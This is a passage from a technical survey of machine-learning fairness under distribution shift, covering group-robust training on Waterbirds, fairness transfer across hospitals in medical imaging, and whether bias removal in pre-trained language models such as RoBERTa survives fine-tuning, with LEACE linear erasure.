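| Statistic | Fairness criterion or method | Domain-generalisation method |
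|---|---|---|
| Equal average loss in every group | Risk parity, for example through CVaR fairness | Risk extrapolation (REx) |
| Lowest possible loss in the worst group | Minimax fairness | Group DRO |
| Lowest possible loss under the worst reweighting, with groups unknown | Fairness without demographics | Distributionally robust optimisation |
| Same chance of a positive label at the same representation | Sufficiency | IRM |
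| Same average prediction among people with the same label | Equalized odds | Class-conditional adversarial training |
| Same gap between predicted and actual rates at every score | Multicalibration | None listed |

They leave the fairness entry for group DRO empty, but minimax fairness fits there, as Yang and colleagues noted. Their appendix also pairs demographic parity with marginal invariance. The methods correspond only in what they compute, because the two fields choose their statistics for different purposes.

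In *FAIRM*, Li and Zhang (2024) define environments by sensitive attributes. They prove that, under certain conditions, one set of constraints gives both multicalibration and the lowest worst-case error in environments not seen in training. Their experiments used only synthetic data and handwritten digits.

### Inferring groups that nobody recorded

Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, and IRM requires an environment label. Creager and colleagues developed EIIL for datasets with neither. It first trains a reference model in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then gives each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments, and adjusts these probabilities to maximize the reference model's IRM penalty. Finally, it trains a new model with IRM or group DRO on the inferred environments.

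Suppose the reference model uses only the background. Of the 1,241 training images over water, 1,057 show waterbirds. If those go into environment 1 and the other 184, which show landbirds, go into environment 2, the reference model's "water" score always means a waterbird in one environment and never in the other. Splitting the land images the same way puts all 240 images whose bird and background don't match into environment 2. Creager and colleagues prove that no other split violates sufficiency more. A new model that has to work in both environments cannot rely on the background.

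| | Ordinary training | Inferred groups | Known groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Online comments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| Coloured digits, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Altered census data, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not tested |

For the census test, the researchers resampled the Adult dataset so that 94% of men and 6% of women had high incomes in the training data, and reversed these shares in the test data. A model that predicted from sex alone would be 94% accurate in training and 6% accurate in the test. Testing with such an extreme shift can reveal reliance on sex, but it doesn't estimate a model's performance on real data. Adversarially reweighted learning, a fairness method that also works without group labels, reached 61.3%.

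The result for comments is weaker than it looks. The reference model that worked best gave every comment the same score, so the two inferred environments were the toxic comments and the harmless ones. The improvement came from weighting the two labels separately, not from any information about the groups that the comments mentioned.

EIIL fails when its reference model is not biased. In the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Shape is right only 75% of the time, because the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so ordinary training learns colour. When they flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, shape predicted the label better than colour did, and ordinary training learned shape and did well, while EIIL did badly. EIIL had presumably split the digits by whether shape gave the right label, which trained the final model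 to avoid using shape. Even on Waterbirds, EIIL worked better when the reference model had seen the training data only once, perhaps because networks learn backgrounds before birds.

### The labels needed for tuning

EIIL still needs group labels for choosing its settings. For Waterbirds, the researchers reused settings that Sagawa and colleagues had chosen with group-labelled validation images. For the comments, they compared settings by worst-group validation accuracy, and for the census data, they allowed each method 20 trials on the test distribution. They acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists EIIL and deep feature reweighting among the methods that need group labels for validation.

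These labels matter more than the training method. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods on four benchmarks. Choosing settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered every method's average worst-group result by between 10 and 24 points.

Ordinary training does surprisingly well when it is tuned on group-labelled validation data. In the same study, it reached 85.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds, up from the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had found with standard settings. Group DRO reached 87.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs. Discarding images at random until each group had 56 gave 89.1%, from only 224 training images. But group DRO did better than tuned ordinary training on the portraits, with 86.9% against 79.7%, and on a dataset of sentence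 pairs where words like "never" predict the label, with 78.0% against 67.6%.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reached a similar conclusion for unseen domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets with nine algorithms, including IRM, group DRO, domain-adversarial training and an MMD penalty, and used the same rules to choose settings for each. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, performed as well as the state of the art. They argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings, because the developer has no data from the domain where the model will be used.

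### When balanced groups are not enough

More recent work shows that equal group proportions do not guarantee robustness. *Mind the Tail* (2026) studies how to choose a small training set from a larger one. On Waterbirds, random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, which rose to 63.7% when the random selection matched the group proportions of the paper's own method. With those proportions fixed, choosing difficult images gave 52.2% and choosing easy ones gave 64.0%. The choice of images within each group therefore made as much difference as the proportions.

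The distribution within a group can also change between training and test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the minority group, and worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods. Group DRO covers any change in the groups' proportions but assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. In data about people, a group such as "women over 60" can change in many ways under the same label.

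*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pre-trained vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, to represent objects independently of their backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when every training bird appeared on its usual background. Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary network reached 38.4% in that case. The method needs no labelled exceptions, but its designers had to know in advance that the model should ignore the background.

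### Are birds a good stand-in for people?

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that results on one benchmark often fail to carry over to another. Deep feature reweighting, the best method on Waterbirds in an earlier comparison, was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Waterbirds passed their tests because ordinary training fails on it, methods get different scores on it, and it ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do. Its results may therefore be a good guide to problems that resemble it.

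Bell and colleagues measure the resemblance by comparing how well a reweighted model and an ordinary one explain the labels of the worst group. A large difference means that a spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. The difference was large on Waterbirds but small on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects on which models do worse outside the West. Bell and colleagues question whether methods designed for spurious correlations would do much to narrow that gap. For a new dataset, they suggest using the method that did best on the benchmark whose score on this measure is most similar. This was the best of three selection rules on five of eight datasets. They also argue that researchers should stop using the celebrity portraits, because the binary gender labels come from outside annotators and reinforce harmful views of gender.

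Tests on data about people have given smaller improvements. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues used IRM to detect toxic comments. Whether a comment mentioned a group such as Muslims matched whether it was labeled toxic 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test.

| Group mentioned | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, IRM |
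|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse people | 63.0% | 62.5% |

The researchers estimated that a model unaffected by the spurious link could reach about 80%. They also found that the IRM model relied on comment length, which had a stable link to toxicity in their data but does not make a comment toxic. So stability across two environments is weak evidence that a model relies on the right feature.

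Waterbirds leaves out the hardest parts of fairness. Everyone agrees that the background should not affect the answer, and researchers can create as many images as they like that break the correlation. Sex or age can be linked to an outcome for several reasons at once, some of them legitimate, and researchers cannot give a person a different life history to find out which reasons apply. The bird labels also don't depend on the background, while labels taken from a bank's or hospital's records may themselves be biased. Creager and colleagues cite the health-care algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues as an example of unfairness that new training methods may be unable to reverse. The algorithm predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and White patients, so group DRO on the same labels would have had little to correct.

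## Medical images: fairness when the hospital or the patients change

In medical images, a patient's sex, age or race can correlate with the recorded diagnosis, and the correlation may differ between hospitals. Nobody designed these correlations, whereas researchers chose how often the birds in Waterbirds matched their backgrounds. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) sort the reasons for such correlations into three types and examine when removing group information from a model helps.

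### Three sources of bias

Let Z be whether a patient has a disease, and Y the label in the records, which may be wrong. Jones and colleagues divide an image into X_Z, the features that the disease causes, and X_A, the features that group membership causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_Z could be the lesion and X_A the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if X_A adds nothing to the prediction once X_Z is known:

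P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

Three differences between groups can break this equality.

| Type | What differs between groups | Example with chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the disease looks | Doctors diagnose women later, so the same disease looks more advanced in their images |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | A larger share of men than of women have the disease |
| Annotation | How doctors label the disease | Doctors record the same disease less readily in women |

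Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 60% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it. At one hospital, half of the men and a tenth of the women have the disease. Among patients with a shadow, 75% of the men and 25% of the women have it. The most accurate model therefore diagnoses the disease in men with a shadow and never in women. If there are as many women as men, this model misdiagnoses 20% of patients, while a model that uses only the shadow misdiagnoses 26%.

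At a second hospital, half of the women have the disease as well. The model that uses sex misses all of these cases, and its error rate rises to 40%. The model that uses only the shadow has an error rate of 30%. Ignoring sex therefore raises the error rate at the first hospital and lowers it at the second.

### A proof that removal is futile without a shift

Jones and colleagues state this pattern as a theorem. They call removal effective if it takes out group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the remaining representation predicts the test labels as well as the full image does. Removal cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution.

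The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps exactly the features that help to predict the label. Such training keeps X_A only if X_A helps, so removal can be effective only if the training data are biased. For harmlessness, the proof splits the information that the image carries about the label into two parts:

I(Y; X_Z, X_A) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z),

where I is mutual information. A representation built from X_Z alone can hold at most the first part. It loses nothing only if the second part is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased. If the two datasets had the same distribution, it would have to be both biased and unbiased.

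A network can make its representation independent of the group by using X_A to cancel a difference between groups, so one step of this proof is wrong to assume that every such representation ignores X_A. Suppose the heart is 12 cm wide in healthy women and 14 cm wide in women with an enlarged heart. In men, the widths are 14 and 16 cm, and the disease is equally common in both sexes. A network that subtracts the normal width for the patient's sex gets 0 for every healthy patient and 2 for every ill one. This number identifies the disease perfectly and is independent of sex, yet the network had to recognise the patient's sex to compute it. If ordinary training would have kept width and sex as separate features, removing the information about sex is effective and harmless here.

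With unlimited data from one distribution, a constraint cannot raise the best achievable accuracy. This conclusion is weaker, but it holds in every case. With little data, a constraint might still help by discouraging a network from learning accidental patterns. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters for large networks trained on large datasets. Their theorem concerns only accuracy, so it is not a reason for a hospital to reject equal rates if it wants them for their own sake.

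### When removal helped

Jones and colleagues used five collections of medical images (two of chest X-rays, two of skin and one of retinas) to test whether removal helps under a shift. Pairing each collection with its available sensitive attributes gave eleven combinations. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each training set by altering the data for half of the ill patients in one group. They blurred these patients' images to create a presentation difference, deleted the patients to create a prevalence difference, and relabelled them as healthy to create an annotation difference.

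They compared ordinary training with an adversarial method and a class-conditional adversarial method. They ran each method five times on four versions of the data and eleven combinations, for a total of 660 training runs. They did not alter the test images.

When the training data were also unaltered, adversarial removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all eleven combinations. When the training data were biased, removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only if the bias was in presentation and a network could easily predict the group from the image. It helped little under the other two types of bias. Where the group was hard to predict, removal substantially lowered accuracy for both groups. The class-conditional method showed the same pattern.

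Jones and colleagues suggest that a network can discard a clearly visible group signal without disturbing much else, whereas a faint signal overlaps with signs of the disease. Their simulation of presentation bias may also have favoured removal. Only ill members of one group had blurred images, so blur predicted both the disease and the group. An adversary trained to predict the group will detect the blur, and removing that information stops the network from using blur as a sign of disease. Later diagnosis of a disease in women does not add a separate feature like blur to the images.

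The experiment also tests particular adversaries rather than perfect removal. Jones and colleagues chose settings at which the adversary was little more accurate than always guessing the larger group, but Parikh and colleagues' X-ray experiments showed that a new probe can still detect group information that such an adversary misses.

### From one hospital to others

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested the same kinds of methods on real differences between hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on a Boston collection of 357,167 chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or the absence of any abnormality. The sensitive attribute was age, sex, race, or sex and race combined.

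The researchers trained networks with six methods, including ordinary training, resampling, group DRO and domain-adversarial training, using 12 settings and three repeats for each combination. They then tested the networks on five collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Their fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often the network misses an illness.

On the Boston data, ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Networks whose representations revealed more about the group usually had larger gaps. Across networks trained to detect any abnormality, this correlation was 0.82 for age. Group DRO and adversarial training could close a 20-point age gap in detecting enlarged hearts while keeping a similar AUROC, though in some tasks the fairer networks' calibration was less even across groups.

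These improvements often failed to carry over. A network's AUROC in Boston predicted its AUROC elsewhere well in all 16 combinations of task and attribute, but its fairness gap in Boston was a much less reliable predictor of its gap elsewhere. The correlation between the Boston gap and the external gap was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more. The results for race come from only one of the five external collections, because the other four did not record it.

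A gap can open because a change of hospital affects one group more than another:

target gap = source gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate.

In one case, Yang and colleagues trained a network in California and tested it in Boston. The share of ill patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men, so the gap between them widened from about 0.1 points to 3.2. The gap alone does not show that the network performed worse for both groups.

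Differences in prevalence explained only part of the problem. The researchers balanced a test set so that every combination of age and race had the same share of ill patients, but substantial gaps remained.

### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

A developer who has only Boston data must choose one of the networks. Yang and colleagues kept those whose AUROC was within 5% of the best ordinary network's and compared eight ways of choosing among them. They measured how much larger each chosen network's external gap was than the smallest gap available, averaged over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network whose representation contained the least information about the group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, domain-adversarial training had the smallest average external gap.

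The paper gives p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons. A rank test on 42 results per method could not produce a p-value that small. The values appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same results, and drawing more resamples would shrink the p-values further. The direction of the finding may well be right, but it is much less certain than the p-values indicate.

Adversarial training looks better here than in Jones and colleagues' experiments partly because they measured accuracy in each group, while Yang and colleagues measured the gap between groups. A network can narrow the gap by levelling down, even if its overall AUROC stays within 5% of the best. Age, sex and race are also easy to detect in chest X-rays, and Jones and colleagues found that removing group information did the least harm when the group was easy to detect.

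Overall performance can also fall at a new site. A 2025 systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that on data from outside the development setting, models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly clear). Sensitivity (the share of ill people they detect) stayed above 85% in most of these tests. The review covers overall performance, so it is not a replication of the fairness findings.

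### Finding out what changed

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) developed tests to identify which parts of the data differ between two sites. The developer first draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the paper's dermatology graph, age and sex affect which skin condition a patient has, and all three affect the photograph.

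The developer then tests each variable in turn, holding its causes fixed. For example, to compare how common eczema is at two sites, the developer weights the patients so that both sites have the same mix of ages and sexes. If the weighted rates still differ by more than chance would explain, something other than age and sex has changed. Photographs have too many pixels to compare this way, so the researchers compared the outputs of a network trained at the first site.

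They applied the tests to two models, the first of which identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 US sites and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the model's top three included the right condition. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points in the US and 12.86 points in Colombia.

The second model uses health records from a single Boston hospital to predict whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. The researchers trained it on general wards and tested it on cardiac wards. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points on both types of ward, but the affected group changed. For patients aged 45–64, the model's accuracy was below average on the general wards and above average on the cardiac wards.

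| | Skin photographs, US to Colombia | Health records, general to cardiac wards |
|---|---|---|
| Who the patients are | Older (median age 44 instead of 40), with a similar mix of sexes | Older, and 65% men instead of 50% |
| Illnesses, at the same age and sex | 3 of 27 categories of skin condition differ in frequency | 5 of 30 existing illnesses differ in frequency |
| Other data, with causes held fixed | The photographs differ | Treatments differ, while the tests detected no change in laboratory results and vital signs or in the chance of a long stay |

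Both cases therefore combine several shifts, whereas most theory allows only one. For example, among older women with one type of skin growth, the typical case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia. The tests do not show which of these changes caused the larger age gap. They can also miss changes when samples are small, so Schrouff and colleagues advise using them to find problems, not to certify that something stayed the same. The results also depend on the causal graph, and a cause missing from it could make one kind of shift look like another.

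The researchers tried to remove the hospital model's accuracy gap between age groups by adjusting its predictions to satisfy equalized odds on the general wards. The gap there fell from about 7 points to 0.8. On the cardiac wards, it rose to 11.4 points and the violation of equalized odds rose from 0.05 to 0.16, so the hospital would have been better off using the unadjusted model there.

### Bounding how far a gap can grow

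A developer who knows something about the target can try to prevent such failures. Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, derive a limit on the gap in false positive rates at a new site. The gap can grow by at most the change in one group's rate plus the change in the other's. Each change is in turn at most half the divergence that Ben-David and colleagues defined, measured between source and target among that group's true negatives. Leaving out a term for sampling error, this gives

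target gap ≤ source gap + ½ d₀ + ½ d₁,

where d₀ and d₁ are the divergences for groups 0 and 1. The published version has two more terms, for the errors of the best classifier across both sites. They can be set to zero here, because a classifier that always predicts "negative" is never wrong about true negatives.

As in LAFTR, both groups count equally, however small one is. This bound, like Ben-David's, is too loose to serve as a guarantee. If both divergences are only 0.1, it still allows the gap to grow by 10 points. Equalized odds requires the same comparison for the true positives as well.

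Schumann and colleagues turned the bound into a training method. Alongside the usual loss, they penalise the gap between groups and the distance between source and target predictions among true negatives, using the MMD from MinDiff. The developer needs some target examples with both labels and group membership.

They tested it on Adult and COMPAS, moving from one sensitive attribute to another within the same dataset rather than from one population to another. In one test on Adult, they had 1,000 people of each race but only 50 of each sex. Penalising the race gap alone left a gap of 6.1 points in false positive rates between the sexes. Penalising both gaps left 2.0 points, and adding the distance penalty left 0.8. With 1,000 people of each sex, the distance penalty no longer helped. The figures are optimistic because the paper reports each method's smallest gap on the target across different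 penalty strengths. They also provide little evidence about how the method would perform after a change of hospital.

### Choosing features that stay stable

Singh and colleagues assume that the developer has no target data but can draw a causal graph with arrows showing what may change. For equalized odds, the developer looks for a set of features S that meets two conditions:

- P(Y | S) is the same at every site, so the features keep their meaning.
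- P(S | Y, A) is the same at every site, so each group's error rates stay the same.

The developer then applies an ordinary fairness constraint to a model that uses only S. In Singh and colleagues' example, a model predicts flu from age, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Some sites have clinicians take the temperature and others rely on patients, so the developer drops temperature, even though it is informative, and keeps age and exposure. They prove that, for demographic parity or for equality of just one of the two error rates, this approach gives the lowest worst-case error of any fair classifier across all sites that meet the conditions.

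They also tried the approach on predictions of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using 24,852 hospital stays. They split the stays at random and then simulated two changes. In the source, they removed half of the women, which lowered their share from 40% to 25%. In the target, they deleted half of the results of a blood test that helps detect the condition. The graph implies that the model should not use this test. The table gives results on the target. Its last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, a performance measure suited to uncommon outcomes. Higher values are better.

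| | Largest violation of equalized odds | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.040 | 0.626 |
| Without the blood test | 0.037 | 0.651 |
| All features, with a fairness constraint | 0.019 | 0.620 |
| Without the blood test, with a fairness constraint | 0.019 | 0.645 |

Dropping the test improved performance, while the constraint halved the violation whether or not the model used the test. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that choosing features helps fairness transfer. The researchers also filled in missing test results with the average, so handling missing data better might have reduced the benefit of dropping the test.

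Schrouff and colleagues used health records from the same database but split them by ward instead of at random. Their attempt to equalize error rates failed on the cardiac wards, and no set of features in their graph met the conditions for a guarantee. The method also cannot handle a direct change in how common a disease is within a group, because patients with the same features then no longer have the same chance of illness. It does not suit photographs well, since a developer cannot sensibly label individual pixels as stable or unstable.

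### Using unlabelled images

Fair consistency regularisation, a 2022 method that Yang and colleagues cite, suits images better. It trains a network to give the same prediction for an image and an altered copy of it, and can use unlabelled target images. The method also aims for similar consistency in every group, because the average over all images could be good even if the network were inconsistent for a small group.

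Training on altered images can help only if the alterations resemble the real differences between sites. Changing an image's brightness may prepare a network for a new scanner, but not for patients whose disease is more advanced.

### Correcting thresholds when base rates change

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a narrower change. The base rate may change by a different amount in each group, but people with the same group and label have the same distribution of features as before. As with class-conditional invariance, each group's error rates survive this change, but demographic parity generally does not. If parity held before, it holds afterwards only when

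(TPR₁ − FPR₁) × change in group 1's base rate = (TPR₂ − FPR₂) × change in group 2's base rate.

To restore parity, a developer needs unlabelled target examples and each person's group. The method estimates each group's new base rate from the model's predictions, much as in the label-shift correction described earlier. It then corrects the scores. If p is a group's old base rate and p′ its new one, the odds of a positive label become

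new odds = old odds × [p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)].

If the base rate rises from 20% to 40%, the odds are multiplied by 2.67, and a score of 0.30 becomes 0.53. Finally, the method sets a threshold for each group so that all groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, using the common rate with the lowest estimated error. It can estimate this error without target labels because it has the new base rates and the error rates have not changed.

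In a simulation, one group's base rate rose from 30% to 50% while the other's fell from 50% to 30%. Without adjustment, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions was 10.6 points. The full method reduced it to 2.0 points, and choosing thresholds on the uncorrected scores reduced it to 2.3, a difference well within the variation between runs. This is expected because the correction preserves the ranking of people within each group, so for any given rate of positive predictions, the same people receive them with or without it. The correction matters only for choosing that rate and for using the scores as probabilities.

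In this simulation, adjusting the thresholds to achieve parity lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 81.0% and raised the equalized-odds gap from about 0.03 to 0.15. A hospital that wants equal error rates should therefore leave the thresholds unchanged under this kind of shift.

Hospitals may not meet this assumption. Schrouff and colleagues found that the dermatology photographs differed between sites even among patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. Equal error rates at one site were therefore not guaranteed to hold at another, and correcting for base rates would have addressed only part of the shift.

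### The lack of unbiased test data

Jones and colleagues argue that it is hard to test whether any method corrects bias. A researcher must train on biased data and measure the result on unbiased data. Researchers rarely know all the biases in a real dataset, and if they had unbiased data, they could train on that instead.

Most researchers therefore add a known bias themselves, as Jones and colleagues did. Deleting half of the ill patients at random is much simpler than the bias that arises when some patients can't afford a doctor, have milder symptoms or go to another hospital. The original data are also probably biased, so the biased ruler effect can make a successful correction look like a failure.

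An unbiased test set does not need to be large enough to train a network. A hospital could pay several specialists to re-examine a few thousand patients. By the earlier audit calculation, about 170 ill patients from the smaller group are usually enough to detect a 10-point gap in true positive rates, if the other group is much larger. But the objection is still partly right, because Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a network's last layer with only 532 images per fit. A hospital with good labels for a few thousand patients might gain more by retraining with some of those labels than by testing a method designed to work without them.

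Better labels do not determine which differences count as bias. For example, a test set with equal rates of breast cancer in women and men would misrepresent the patients a hospital sees.

Data from other hospitals avoid simulated bias, but their recorded labels may be biased. Yang and colleagues measured real changes of site but judged every network against each site's recorded labels. If two hospitals underdiagnose the same group, a network can reproduce the error at both and show no gap. Their results are therefore good evidence that measured fairness often fails to transfer, but weaker evidence about which network is fairest to patients.

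There is less evidence that the remedies work than that the problem exists. Singh and colleagues, and Asiaee and Aryan, both created shifts that matched their methods' assumptions, and Schumann and colleagues changed the sensitive attribute instead of the site. Yang and colleagues reduced gaps at real external sites with adversarial training, but equalizing the odds on general wards widened the gap on cardiac wards.

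Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used. A hospital can also run a model in the background, without showing doctors its predictions, and compare those predictions with what happens to patients in each group. Yang and colleagues call for continued monitoring after that. They noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, did not require tests of clinical AI on outside data and relied on the developer's own assessment.

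## Pre-trained language models: whether bias removal survives fine-tuning

Most developers who work with text start with a language model that another organisation has pre-trained on a large body of text. They then either fine-tune it, by training it further on their own labelled examples, or leave its weights unchanged and instruct it through a prompt. If the first organisation also removed the model's bias, thousands of developers could benefit, including many who have no data on anyone's sex or race. LAFTR was designed for a similar purpose, but its recipients used the representations as they received them. Fine-tuning changes the representation, so it could bring the bias back.

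### Carrying mitigation over to a new dataset

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They fine-tuned it on one dataset with a bias penalty, discarded the final classification layer and kept the rest, the encoder. They then fine-tuned the encoder and a new final layer on a second dataset without the penalty.

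The main test used two hate speech datasets, one from the social network Gab and the other from the forum Stormfront. The bias was a tendency to flag harmless sentences that name a group, such as "I am a Muslim". The penalty discouraged the model from changing its prediction when the researchers deleted the group's name.

The table gives a disparity score on 77,000 test sentences. The score sums the gaps between each group name's false positive rate and the overall rate, so a lower score is better.

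| | Final training on Gab | Final training on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa fine-tuned directly | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Ordinary training on the other dataset first | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Training with the penalty on the other dataset first | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Penalty in the final training | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The mitigated encoder did much better than RoBERTa fine-tuned directly, but most of that improvement came from training on a second hate-speech dataset. The penalty contributed 1.8 and 1.4, which is less than the variation between runs. Its effect was clearer when both stages used halves of the Gab data, and the score fell from 17.7 to 10.0. Applying the penalty in the final training worked far better than applying it only in the earlier stage.

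In another test, the first task was predicting occupations and the second was identifying whom a pronoun refers to. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points with direct fine-tuning, 10.5 after ordinary first-stage training and 9.3 after mitigated training, so the mitigation offset only part of the harm done by the transfer.

Jin and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit lasts because group names had little influence on the prediction in the mitigated encoder, and small changes to the weights barely altered that influence. Fine-tuning therefore had little immediate effect on it. Freezing the encoder to preserve the benefit had mixed results. It lowered the Gab score from 12.2 to 7.8 but raised the Stormfront score from 6.9 to 8.2, and both classifiers became less accurate.

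### When the fine-tuning data matter more

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, also used RoBERTa but intervened before fine-tuning it. They fine-tuned the model either to predict 28 occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies or to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly the model associated "she" or "he" with each occupation. Afterwards, they compared the true positive rates for women's and men's biographies.

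One intervention, SentDebias, subtracts the gender component from each word's vector h:

h′ = h − γ Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ.

The vⱼ are the main directions in which gendered words differ, ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ is how far h extends along vⱼ, and γ = 1 removes that component completely. The edit reduced the associations in the pre-trained model but hardly changed the fine-tuned classifier. At every edit strength, the classifier recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones. Even a network trained from random weights, without pre-training, ended up with much the same disparities between occupations.

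The make-up of the fine-tuning data explained more than the upstream association did. In a regression, a 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies corresponded to a 6.5% increase in their true positive rate relative to men's. Reducing the upstream association by as much as SentDebias did for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5%.

However, when Steed and colleagues rebalanced the data so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the pre-trained model's disparities barely changed. Equal counts do not guarantee unbiased text, because biographies of female surgeons, for example, may still differ in content from those of male surgeons.

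The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues trained the model to ignore group names in a task close to the final one, while Steed and colleagues changed general word associations and then fine-tuned the model on a large dataset from which it could relearn them. Fine-tuning can overwrite the effects of earlier training, so it can remove existing biases but also undo corrections.

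### Linear erasure and LEACE

SentDebias extends an older method for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction by comparing the vectors of pairs such as "she" and "he", and removed it from the vectors of words that should be neutral. After the edit, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that the bias could still be recovered from the edited vectors. "Nurse" remained close to "receptionist" and other words that had leaned toward the same gender, and a classifier could usually tell which gender a word had leaned toward.

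Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that bias removal leaves linear classifiers unable to predict the group better than a constant guess if and only if it makes the groups' average vectors equal. The proof that equal averages are enough starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. With a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, replacing each person's score with their group's average score never raises the expected loss. If the groups share an average vector, this replacement gives everyone the same score, so the classifier cannot beat a constant guess.

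LEACE achieves this condition with the edit

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ),

where μ is the average vector. W rescales the data so that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Of all linear edits that equalise the averages, this one moves the points least, measured by the mean squared distance.

Suppose two women have the vectors (−2, −1) and (0, 1), and two men have (0, −1) and (2, 1). The women's average is (−1, 0) and the men's is (1, 0). Here the formula simplifies to r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₂), which sends each pair to (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Setting the first coordinate to zero would also equalise the averages, but the mean squared movement would be 2 instead of 1. LEACE moves the points less because it keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second one predicts.

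The groups match completely in this example because they have the same spread. If the men had ended up at (−3, −3) and (3, 3), the averages would still coincide, but anyone far from the centre would be a man. A later layer of a neural network can compute that distance. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every non-linear classifier without destroying useful information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) attempts non-linear erasure with an adjustable penalty, so the developer chooses how much usefulness to give up.

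Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of biographies, after which logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. The occupation classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and its gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier, a single layer, on the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction.

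One likely reason is that true positive rates compare women and men in the same occupation, whereas LEACE equalises the averages of women and men across all occupations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that these two goals conflict when base rates differ. A linear score can then have the same average in both groups, overall and within each label, only if its average is also the same for positives and negatives. This is the linear form of the conflict between marginal and class-conditional invariance. He and colleagues therefore erase group differences within each label. On chest X-rays, this recovered most of the diagnostic performance that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE.

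### Prompting leaves the weights alone

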